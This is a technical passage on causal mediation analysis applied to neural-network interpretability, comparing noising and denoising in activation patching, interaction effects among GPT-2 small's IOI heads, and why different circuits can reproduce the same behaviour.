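In a network, researchers can measure natural direct and indirect effects directly, as Vig and colleagues did, so they don't need the most controversial assumption in mediation analysis. In studies of people, nobody observes Y(1, M(0)), the outcome under treatment with the mediator at its untreated value, so researchers estimate its average from two groups in a trial. If the mediator has a few possible values m, Pearl's mediation formula is

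average of Y(1, M(0)) = sum over m of (average Y among treated people with M = m) × (share of untreated people with M = m).

The formula is correct only if M and Y are not confounded in the ordinary sense. The standard derivation also assumes that Y(1, m) is independent of M(0). This is a cross-world assumption because it relates a person's outcome with treatment to the same person's mediator without treatment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls it stronger than the others "because no physical experiment can ensure it".

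Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe how this assumption could fail. Suppose knee surgery (X) improves quality of life (Y) partly by increasing walking speed (M), and that some patients have a gene that damages the knee joint. Without surgery, the gene slows their walking. Surgery replaces the joint and ends this effect, but the gene also interferes with healing and causes scars that lower quality of life.

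Some invented numbers show the resulting error. Half of the patients have the gene. Without surgery, those with the gene walk slowly and the others walk normally. After surgery, the gene has no influence on speed, and quality of life is as follows:

| | Slow walking | Normal walking |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 4 | 6 |
| Without the gene | 4 | 10 |

The true average of Y(1, M(0)) is the average score if everyone had surgery but kept the walking speed they would have had without it. Patients with the gene would walk slowly and score 4, while the others would walk normally and score 10, for an average of 7. The formula instead gives 6. Among patients who had surgery, slow walkers average 4 and normal walkers average 8, and the formula weights these averages equally because half of the patients without surgery walk slowly and half walk normally.

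A larger trial would give the same wrong answer. The gene affects walking speed only in patients who don't have surgery, and it affects quality of life at a given speed only in patients who do, so it doesn't confound the relationship between speed and quality of life within either group.

To check the assumption, researchers would need what Andrews and Didelez, following Robins and Greenland, call a "crossover trial without carryover effects". In such a trial, researchers would observe a person with the treatment, return everything to its earlier state, and observe the same person without it. This is hardly possible with knee surgery, but researchers do the equivalent in a network whenever they use noising. The corrupted run doesn't change the weights, so it can't affect the clean run that follows. With the clean prompt as the treatment, the output of the patched run is Y(1, M(0)) for that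 pair of prompts.

Researchers who study people have to compromise, and Nabi and Benkeser (2026) review the main options in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*. One is to replace each person's M(0) with a mediator value drawn at random from the untreated group. This removes the cross-world assumption, but it measures the effect of changing the mediator's distribution. Another is to imagine splitting the treatment into two components, one that acts only through the mediator and one that acts only outside it. This makes sense for some vaccines but is harder to defend for other treatments. A third is to calculate upper and lower bounds for the effect, although these may be wide.

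Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about networks. They argue that researchers largely cannot verify claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt under an intervention nobody carried out. But if a claim specifies the exact activation to change and its new value, a researcher can test it by carrying out the intervention. A claim that describes the change by its meaning, such as what the model would have done if it had represented a request as harmless, is harder to test because the researcher must first know which activations represent harmlessness.

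### What remains open

The weights of GPT-2 small and the operations it performs with them already explain exactly why it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". That explanation is far too long for anyone to follow, so researchers look for shorter ones. A circuit is a summary of which components matter, and an algorithm is a summary of what their activations represent. The rival explanations that remain are therefore summaries of a computation whose every step is known.

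Researchers can judge a summary only on the inputs and interventions they try. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching score as an average over a population of tests, which includes the prompt pairs and the rule for choosing which components to patch. Two circuits with the same score on one population can therefore have different scores on another. Joshi and colleagues write that an ablation shows a circuit's effect on the evaluated prompts but is "not yet a unique localisation" of the behaviour.

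More varied interventions can break some ties. In *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the tied subcircuits had passed a denoising test and a noising test. When two further tests patched everything outside the subcircuit instead, a single set of nodes scored highest. But several subcircuits with these nodes but different connections still had identical scores. The network was tiny and the tests used only four inputs, so the example shows that such ties can occur, but not how often they occur in language models.

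Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn the search for tie-breaking experiments into a procedure:

1. List the candidate explanations that fit the observations.
2. Find an intervention, within a set limit on its cost, for which at least two candidates predict different results.
3. Carry it out and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
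4. Repeat until no permitted intervention can separate the remaining candidates.

Several candidate explanations may remain at the end, but they all predict the same result for every permitted intervention. If the original list included the true explanation, those predictions are also correct for the network, so the researcher can predict the effects of these interventions without finding a unique explanation.

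Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on networks that classify images of three handwritten digits. In the training images, the hue of the ink tracked the digit's value, so a network could succeed by reading either shape or hue. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit so that its shape and hue no longer matched, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time. Accuracy on the unedited images could not reveal this difference, much as fit cannot distinguish equivalent structural equation models. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image before it stopped.

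The procedure's guarantee depends on the list of candidate explanations. In one test, the network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, so the true explanation was missing from the list. The procedure could still finish normally and issue a guarantee that was false for interventions on that unit. Khanzadeh and colleagues then checked with 20 random interventions, which exposed 69% of these false guarantees. Nobody can list every plausible explanation of a language model's behaviour, so the true one could well be missing.

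### Activations that no input produces

Because researchers can set any activation, they may create a combination of activations that never occurs on any input. When a researcher patches head 8.6, the head's new output is one it produces on some other sentence, but the rest of the network is still processing the original sentence. The same problem applies to Y(1, M(0)) in general, since it combines two situations that can't occur together. If a network responds unusually to such a combination, the result is true of the network but may not show how it processes ordinary text.

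Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how easily patching can produce combinations of activations that don't occur naturally. Suppose that two neurons' natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that some patches will produce activations outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common intervention methods on real networks. With each method, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

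Such differences can be harmless, for example when an activation has moved in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer's output. In other cases they can activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Lin and Liu list the absence of such pathways among the assumptions that activation patching requires.

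Grant and colleagues construct a small example with three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network answers "A" if the sum of the three outputs is above zero. Each class has two natural activations, and the intervention adds the average difference between A and B to each activation from class B:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
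| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention makes the network answer "A" in both cases. But in case 1 the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation, so the intervention's success doesn't show that the network uses this direction to tell A from B.

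When Grant and colleagues move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, unit 3 becomes inactive and the network no longer answers "A". They take this to confirm that the effect came from the unnatural activation. The test is weaker than it looks, because the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two A activations, which no input produces either and which the network doesn't classify as A. Averages of natural activations can be unnatural too, which also matters for researchers who ablate components by setting them to their mean.

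An unnatural activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a context signal and a third answer, "C". The altered activation still produces "A" when the signal is weak, but it produces "C" when the signal is somewhat stronger, even though a signal of that strength does not produce "C" with natural activations. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which is infeasible.

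As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training the method that finds the directions to patch. The penalty grows as the patched activations move away from natural ones that should have the same meaning. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched activations more natural without reducing the accuracy of the intervention. They caution that the penalty reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell which differences between patched and natural activations are harmful.

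A stricter solution is to change only the input. *The Tangled Web They Weave* includes ablations of this kind, in which the new input passes through an unchanged network. If the input is ordinary, all the activations are natural. But a new input usually changes many components at once, so a researcher who permits no other intervention has the same limitation as Shuman and colleagues, who could assign X but not M. Isolating one component requires combining values from different runs, which may never occur together naturally.

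## Which causal effect patching measures

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task by noising and by denoising, using the same sentence pairs. Head 8.6 had the largest effect under noising but ranked 133rd under denoising. Both results are valid because noising and denoising estimate different causal effects, and a head can have a large effect of one kind and almost none of the other.

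### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third, C, and only C affects the output. Suppose that (A, B) is (1,1) on the clean prompt and (0,0) on the corrupted prompt.

If C is an AND gate, it outputs 1 only when A and B are both 1. Noising A changes the state from (1,1) to (0,1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Denoising A changes the state from (0,0) to (1,0), and the output stays at 0, so the effect is 0.

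If C is an OR gate, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Noising A again gives (0,1), but the output stays at 1, so the effect is 0. Denoising A gives (1,0), and the output rises from 0 to 1, so the effect is 1.

| C | Output at (1,1) | at (0,1) | at (1,0) | at (0,0) | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
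| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The results for B are the same, because the gates are symmetric. A researcher who only uses noising will therefore find both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, and one who only uses denoising will find the reverse. The two methods agree when C adds its inputs.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this pattern to sort the connections inside GPT-2 small. They found one circuit by noising and another of about the same size by denoising. They classed connections that appeared only in the noising circuit as AND, those that appeared only in the denoising circuit as OR, and those in both as adders. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For AND connections, removing one changed the predictions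 about as much as removing two. Removing one OR connection changed them little, and removing two adder connections changed them clearly more than removing one.

On the IOI task, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different roles. That makes sense if heads with the same role can replace each other and heads with different roles depend on each other. The number of gates of each type is less informative, because it depended on the search algorithm. One algorithm found nearly equal numbers of the three types, and another found far more adders.

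### The interaction term

Most components of a real network don't behave exactly like gates, so a general formula is useful. In the earlier notation, Y(1, M(0)) is the logit difference when the model runs on the clean prompt (1) but a head's output is replaced with its output on the corrupted prompt (0).

```
NIE         = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))        noising
PIE         = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))        denoising
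interaction = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))
```

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the third, so

NIE = PIE + interaction.

Both effects come from changing the head's output by the same amount, but everything that bypasses the head is clean during noising and corrupted during denoising. The interaction measures how much the head's effect depends on whether everything else is clean or corrupted. It is 1 for the AND gate, −1 for the OR gate and 0 for the sum.

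Interactions are familiar in medicine. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mention a study in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and prevent it in older ones. A single number can't describe alcohol's effect when it varies with age in this way.

The total effect of switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt is the sum of the PIE, the interaction and the pure direct effect, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)). Sometimes the interaction accounts for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Like the inputs to an AND gate, the drug and the activated proteins have no effect without each other, so the pure direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

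Whether this drug's effect is direct or indirect depends on which effect includes the interaction. The natural indirect effect (NIE) includes it, so by that measure the drug works entirely through the proteins. If the interaction is counted in the direct effect instead, none of the drug's effect goes through them. Both decompositions add up to the correct total effect.

Epidemiologists encountered this problem long before interpretability researchers did. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) showed that if an exposure and an intermediate variable interact to cause disease, even a trial that randomizes both the exposure and a treatment blocking the intermediate cannot separate direct from indirect effects. Such a trial can still estimate how much of the disease caused by the exposure could be prevented by controlling the intermediate,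 which is often what a doctor wants to know. In 2013, Tyler VanderWeele published a decomposition with a separate term for the interaction, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply it to transformers.

Four runs of a network are enough to calculate every term: one on each prompt without patching, one with noising and one with denoising. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that researchers could learn something about the biology from the interaction itself, though they often treat it as a statistical nuisance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of interactions in networks.

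### When noising and denoising agree

To find out how much the choice matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every attention head in several language models, including three sizes of GPT-2 and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They ran each patch in full instead of using the faster approximations common in large studies. For each task, they ranked the heads by average NIE and again by average PIE, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

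| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The same two names, swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | The starting year changes to one ending in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
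| Greater-than | The starting year changes to one ending in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. A task on gender bias fell in between, at 0.603. The rankings agreed best when the clean and corrupted prompts were most similar.

There is a mathematical reason for this. The later layers receive the sum of the head's output and everything that bypasses it. Let δ_M be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in the rest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

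|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × maximum curvature,

where ‖ ‖ is the size of a change. The curvature measures how quickly the slope of the output changes as the residual stream changes. (Formally, it is the largest second derivative in any direction, over the region between the four runs.)

A one-dimensional example shows how the bound works. Suppose the head contributes m, the rest contributes b, and the later layers square the sum, so that Y = (m + b)². If m and b both go from 0 to 1, then

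- NIE = (1 + 1)² − (0 + 1)² = 3
- PIE = (1 + 0)² − (0 + 0)² = 1
- interaction = 3 − 1 = 2

The second derivative of a square is 2, so the bound is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, which equals the interaction. If m and b only go from 0 to 0.5, the interaction is 0.5, a quarter as large. The interaction would be zero, however different the prompts were, if the later layers only scaled the sum, as in Y = 3(m + b).

The bound is an upper limit, so it allows a small interaction even when the prompts are very different. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The bound also helps to explain why Vig and colleagues had earlier found the two effects almost equal for attention heads, since their prompts in that experiment differed by a single pronoun.

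Despite this agreement, very similar prompts are not always the best choice, because swapping the same two names hides the heads that detect repetition. Noising then ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26. With three unrelated names, one of those four heads ranks second in the whole model.

Tests on artificial networks can also make a method look more reliable than it is. Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Because the correct circuit is known in advance, researchers use such networks to evaluate methods for finding circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in 129 compiled programs. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Even in the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

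This happens because Tracr keeps each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. The effects of changing different variables are therefore mostly additive, so finding the right circuit in these programs barely tests how a method handles interactions, which are common in trained language models.

### What happens to the IOI heads

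For GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the effects of all 26 heads in the IOI circuit, averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs with unrelated names. These five show how far the measures can diverge:

| Head | Role | PIE | Interaction | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
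| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Denoising head 9.9, which copies "Mary" to the output, raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than denoising any other head does. But noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the network makes up for most of the loss. Noising head 9.6, a name mover, improves the model's performance, so anyone who relied on noising alone would conclude that it is one of the three most harmful heads in the model.

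Head 8.6, which turns the name movers' attention away from "John", has the opposite pattern. The corrupted sentence has no "John" to ignore and no "Mary" to copy, so patching in the head's clean output barely changes the logit difference. In the clean sentence, where the name movers can attend to either name, the same output contributes 1.214 to the logit difference.

Neither ranking recovers the published circuit. The top 26 heads by NIE include all nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads, while the top 26 by PIE include only one of them, head 5.5. However, the four backup heads that behave like name movers rank higher by PIE (between 4th and 12th) than by NIE (between 15th and 128th).

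The sign of the interaction is also harder to interpret than in the toy gates. It is positive for both head 5.5 and head 10.7, but when the rest of the network is in its clean state, head 5.5 helps more and head 10.7 hurts less. The averages don't describe every sentence well either. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across sentence pairs is larger than the average PIE.

### Why this is not equivalence

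Denoising and noising rank heads 9.9 and 8.6 in opposite orders of importance. This is not another case of several explanations fitting the same evidence, though it can look like one.

Equivalent structural equation models fit the same data equally well but differ in their causal implications, such as whether changing M would change Y at all. At most one of them can be right, and researchers can't tell which from those data.

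The values 2.575 and 0.294 are both correct, but they come from different experiments. A researcher who prefers noising and one who prefers denoising would agree on the output of all four runs, and therefore on every number in the table. They would disagree only about which difference to call the head's importance, and they can settle that by stating which difference they mean.

The two numbers measure different effects. Noising shows how much performance a working model would lose if one head stopped passing on its information about this prompt. Denoising shows how much that head's information could improve performance in a model that otherwise lacks it. A researcher who wants to disable a behaviour by removing one head needs the noising result. Denoising is more useful for finding which heads write the name "Mary" to the output, since noising shows almost no effect for head 9.9.

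A researcher who knows the interaction can also calculate one number from the other, but can't use the correlations to work out the direction of an arrow when models are equivalent.

### Effects of groups

Researchers rarely stop at single heads. To calculate a circuit's faithfulness, they ablate every head outside it at once, and the effect of ablating a group need not equal the sum of its members' effects. For two components or groups, A and B,

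effect of ablating both = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction.

In the greater-than task, for example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects (0.891). This extra 0.216 is the cross-interaction. The two MLPs partly do the same work, so each matters more when the other is missing.

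Ablating the IOI circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating every head had the smaller effect in 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so the result isn't caused by a few odd sentences.

The formula shows where the difference comes from. With the circuit intact, ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, which is the shortfall in the circuit's faithfulness mentioned earlier. Since 4.75 + 1.44 is far more than 3.68, the cross-interaction is large and negative, at −2.52. With the circuit already ablated, ablating the other heads *raises* the logit difference by 1.08, so without the circuit these heads push the model towards the wrong name.

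This makes it risky to describe a circuit as responsible for some percentage of a behaviour. On that reading, the IOI circuit would be responsible for 129% (4.75 / 3.68) of what all the heads contribute. A faithfulness score is also a noising effect. It measures the other heads' effect while the circuit is intact, and that effect may be quite different when the circuit is not intact.

Adding up scores for single heads won't solve the problem. An exact account of the effect of ablating 26 heads together needs a term for each head and for every combination of two or more, about 67 million terms in all. Nobody can measure all of these, so researchers have to choose which combinations to test.

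### Redundant causes

Philosophers have long discussed causes that seem to have no effect when tested by removal. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two of their cases to neural networks. In one, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, yet it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. This is overdetermination, in which several causes operate at once and each would have been enough.

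Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. This is a case of preemption, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had missed. Mueller classifies the backup heads in the IOI circuit as an example, along with the Hydra effect, in which later layers of a language model compensate for the loss of an earlier one.

Preemption is the easier of the two to detect, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see which others begin to matter. Compensation also tends to be incomplete. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, it was about 70% in the work on the Hydra effect, so ablating a component still reveals about 30% of its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial compensation for many attention heads in later layers, across model sizes and families.

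When an effect is overdetermined, a search by noising has no obvious place to start. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in networks often add up, in which case each one has a measurable effect. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues later found in GPT-2 small may be examples of overdetermination, but their test shows only that the model can do without one of the connections. That would be true whether both connections are active or one is a backup.

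Mueller advises counting a component as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour *or* if activating it produces the behaviour. In the toy circuits, this rule identifies both inputs of each gate as causes. In the IOI circuit, it would include heads 8.6 and 9.9.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests a more targeted search. It scores each head by how much its effect grows when the three name movers are removed, and checks whether the eight known backup heads score highest. With ordinary ablation of single heads, a randomly chosen backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. With the new score, the figure is 94%. The comparison somewhat favors the new score, though, because Wang and colleagues originally found those eight heads in much the same way.

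There is also some doubt about whether the network repairs itself at all. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent repair in the IOI circuit comes from opposition between heads that already exists in the undisturbed model. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference and another head, reacting to it, subtracts 1. Ablating the name mover removes both contributions, so the logit difference falls by 2 instead of 3. The second head has only stopped subtracting, but the result looks the same as if a backup head had taken over a third of the name mover's work.

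Head 10.7 seems to behave roughly this way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its NIE is −1.249 in the intact model but rises to +0.27 once the name movers are ablated. On the IOI task, all seven heads that fitted the proportional rule in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* were counterweights. Heads that don't fit the rule could still be real backups.

Noising makes the name movers' own scores too low whether the other heads are backups or counterweights, but the distinction affects how a researcher describes those other heads. A backup does little until the name movers are ablated, whereas a counterweight is already active, so measuring what each head writes to the output before and after the ablation can tell them apart.

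## Different circuits that reproduce the same behaviour

Two research teams can agree on how to measure a head's effect and still propose different circuits. If both circuits reproduce the network's behaviour equally well, they resemble a pair of equivalent structural equation models. But "equally well" has a looser meaning for circuits than for structural equation models, because it depends on how the teams test the circuits.

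### When two circuits count as equivalent

Whether two structural equation models are equivalent doesn't depend on the data set. For circuits, a researcher first has to choose a behaviour, a set of inputs, a method of ablating everything outside the circuit, a metric and a tolerance ε. A circuit passes the test if

|circuit's score − full model's score| ≤ ε,

and two circuits are equivalent under that test if both pass.

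Suppose that two heads, A and B, each output 1 if a sentence repeats a name and 0 if it doesn't. A later component adds their outputs and answers "yes" if the sum is above zero, so it works as an OR gate. Half of the test sentences repeat a name. These are the shares of correct answers when a researcher keeps some heads and ablates the rest:

| Heads kept | Other heads set to 0 | Other heads set to their mean, 0.5 |
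|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 100% | 50% |
| B only | 100% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |

Under zero ablation, head A alone and head B alone each reproduce the behaviour perfectly, so there are two minimal circuits with no shared head. Under mean ablation, an ablated head always adds 0.5 to the sum, which makes the network answer "yes" to every input. Only the circuit containing both heads then reproduces the behaviour.

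The choice of metric and test sentences also affects whether a circuit passes. If the network's confidence grows with the sum, then A alone (with B at zero) gets every "yes" right but with half the usual confidence, so it passes on accuracy and fails on logit difference. If B misses repetitions that are far apart, adding long sentences to the test will distinguish the two circuits.

Circuits A and B are each sufficient for the behaviour, and a researcher can say so of both without contradiction. They become rival explanations when one researcher claims that the network relies on A and not B, and another claims the reverse. Both of those claims are false, because the network combines the circuits through an OR gate. Researchers can detect the gate by ablating A alone, B alone, and then both together.

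Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found that the ablation method can matter just as much in a trained language model. He selected 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B and tested them on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the selected neurons their values from other capital questions also changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. The model's preference depended on these activations even though they apparently carried no information about the particular city. A circuit that leaves these neurons out would therefore lose little if they were given values from other questions, but much more if they were set to zero.

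### Counting every explanation of a small network

In 2025, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues listed all the alternative explanations of how tiny neural networks work, as statisticians list all the alternatives to a small path model. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough that they could check every candidate explanation against the criteria interpretability researchers already use.

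They tried two strategies. The first starts by looking for a circuit and interprets it afterwards:

1. List the ways of keeping some neurons and connections and removing the others.
2. Run each of these circuits on the inputs and keep the ones that make no errors.
3. For each remaining circuit, look for ways to read its neurons as logic gates.

One XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, and each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average. That makes about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation.

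One circuit can have hundreds of interpretations because its activations are continuous numbers, while logic gates use only true and false. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its value is 0 for (0,0), 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), and 2 for (1,1). The neuron computes OR if values above 0.5 count as true, and AND if only values above 1.5 do. An interpretation is acceptable as long as its gates are consistent with one another across the whole circuit.

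The second strategy starts from an algorithm, such as computing XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The researcher looks for neurons that could hold the algorithm's intermediate values, then tests the match by intervening on both. For example, the researcher replaces the value of the "A or B" step with its value on another input, and replaces the activations of the matching neurons with their activations on that same input. If the match is correct, the algorithm and the network should give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions on which the two outputs agree. In the XOR network, two algorithms achieved perfect IIA, with 159 perfect minimal mappings in total.

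| Question | Answers in one XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which circuit produces the behaviour? | 85 |
| What do the parts of a given circuit compute? | 535.8 on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | 2 |
| Which neurons carry out the algorithm? | 159 mappings, across both algorithms |

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks grew. It fell when a network learned several functions at once, perhaps because fewer neurons and connections were unused. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in part of a network that classifies handwritten digits.

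### What the counts include

These numbers overstate the disagreement if many of the explanations are variants of each other. Suppose a circuit reproduces XOR and six further connections make no difference to the output. A researcher can include or leave out each of the six, which gives 2⁶ = 64 perfect circuits with the same working part. The count of 85 may include many such variants, so we can't infer from it how many circuits differ in substance.

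Some interpretations could also differ only in their labels. If a neuron's high values are read as "false" instead of "true", an AND gate becomes a NAND gate, and a matching change in the next gate cancels the difference. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss as padded versions of one another, because each is minimal, but they may still overlap heavily.

A 2026 workshop paper, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, supports the suspicion that many circuits are variants of one another. It also studied small networks trained on Boolean tasks, and again wider hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits. When the tasks became simpler, however, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway while the number of redundant circuits increased. A network can therefore have many circuits but only one underlying route from input to output. Training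 methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly related to uniqueness.

The toy scale is another limitation. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit needs four correct answers to be perfect, which is a much easier test than a language model's circuit faces. In the toy network with tied subcircuits described earlier, some subcircuits matched the network on one set of inputs but diverged from it on another. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) add in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that these toy circuits differ in kind from those in a transformer, where components communicate through the residual stream.

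Méloux, Maniu and colleagues can reply that scale seems to make the problem worse, given how quickly the number of explanations grew. Longer training, noisy training and training on several tasks didn't eliminate it either. But the growth in tiny networks may not carry over to language models, because larger networks have more subsets of components to choose from but are also tested on far more inputs. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

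### Unstable searches

Language models have too many possible circuits for anyone to check them all. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between components in the usual graph of the model, so it has 2^32,500 possible circuits. Researchers therefore use search programs, and when two searches return different circuits, the reason may be noise in the search.

Early work mostly evaluated one circuit at a time. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation method, and that a circuit with a good average score can do very badly on individual sentences. In the same year, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi and colleagues, presented statistical tests for a proposed circuit. These tests can reject a bad circuit, but none requires a search through other circuits, so they can't show that a good one has no equivalents.

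Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the extreme scores on individual sentences are mostly harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's change in output divided by the full model's change. If the full model's change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, faithfulness is 21 instead of the ideal 1, although the outputs differ by only 0.20. In their experiments, the worst scores usually came from sentences where changing the prompt barely changed the full model's output.

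The circuits themselves also vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced the variation from the effects of single connections up to whole circuits. They first measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small. An effect typically varied from one sentence to the next by about half its average size. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which saves time by estimating the effects from gradients, added so much noise that the variation often exceeded the average effect.

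They then repeated the circuit search, each time with a new sample drawn from the same sentences. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have this score if they shared about 72.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one group of settings produced a circuit with 28 connections and another a circuit with 10. The two had almost the same error rate, 19% and 20%, but a Jaccard index of only 0.086, which means that they shared three connections. (Because of the difference in size, the index couldn't have been higher than 0.36.)

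Pairs like this come close to meeting the definition of equivalent circuits, but many of the other unstable circuits don't, because they hardly reproduce the behaviour. On the IOI task in the same model, the circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different prediction from the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs. If neither of two circuits reproduces the behaviour, we can learn little about rival explanations by comparing them.

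Méloux and colleagues distinguish between equivalent circuits and unstable results. If several circuits are equivalent, no amount of data will single one out, whereas instability may come from small samples or rough estimates and could be reduced with better methods.

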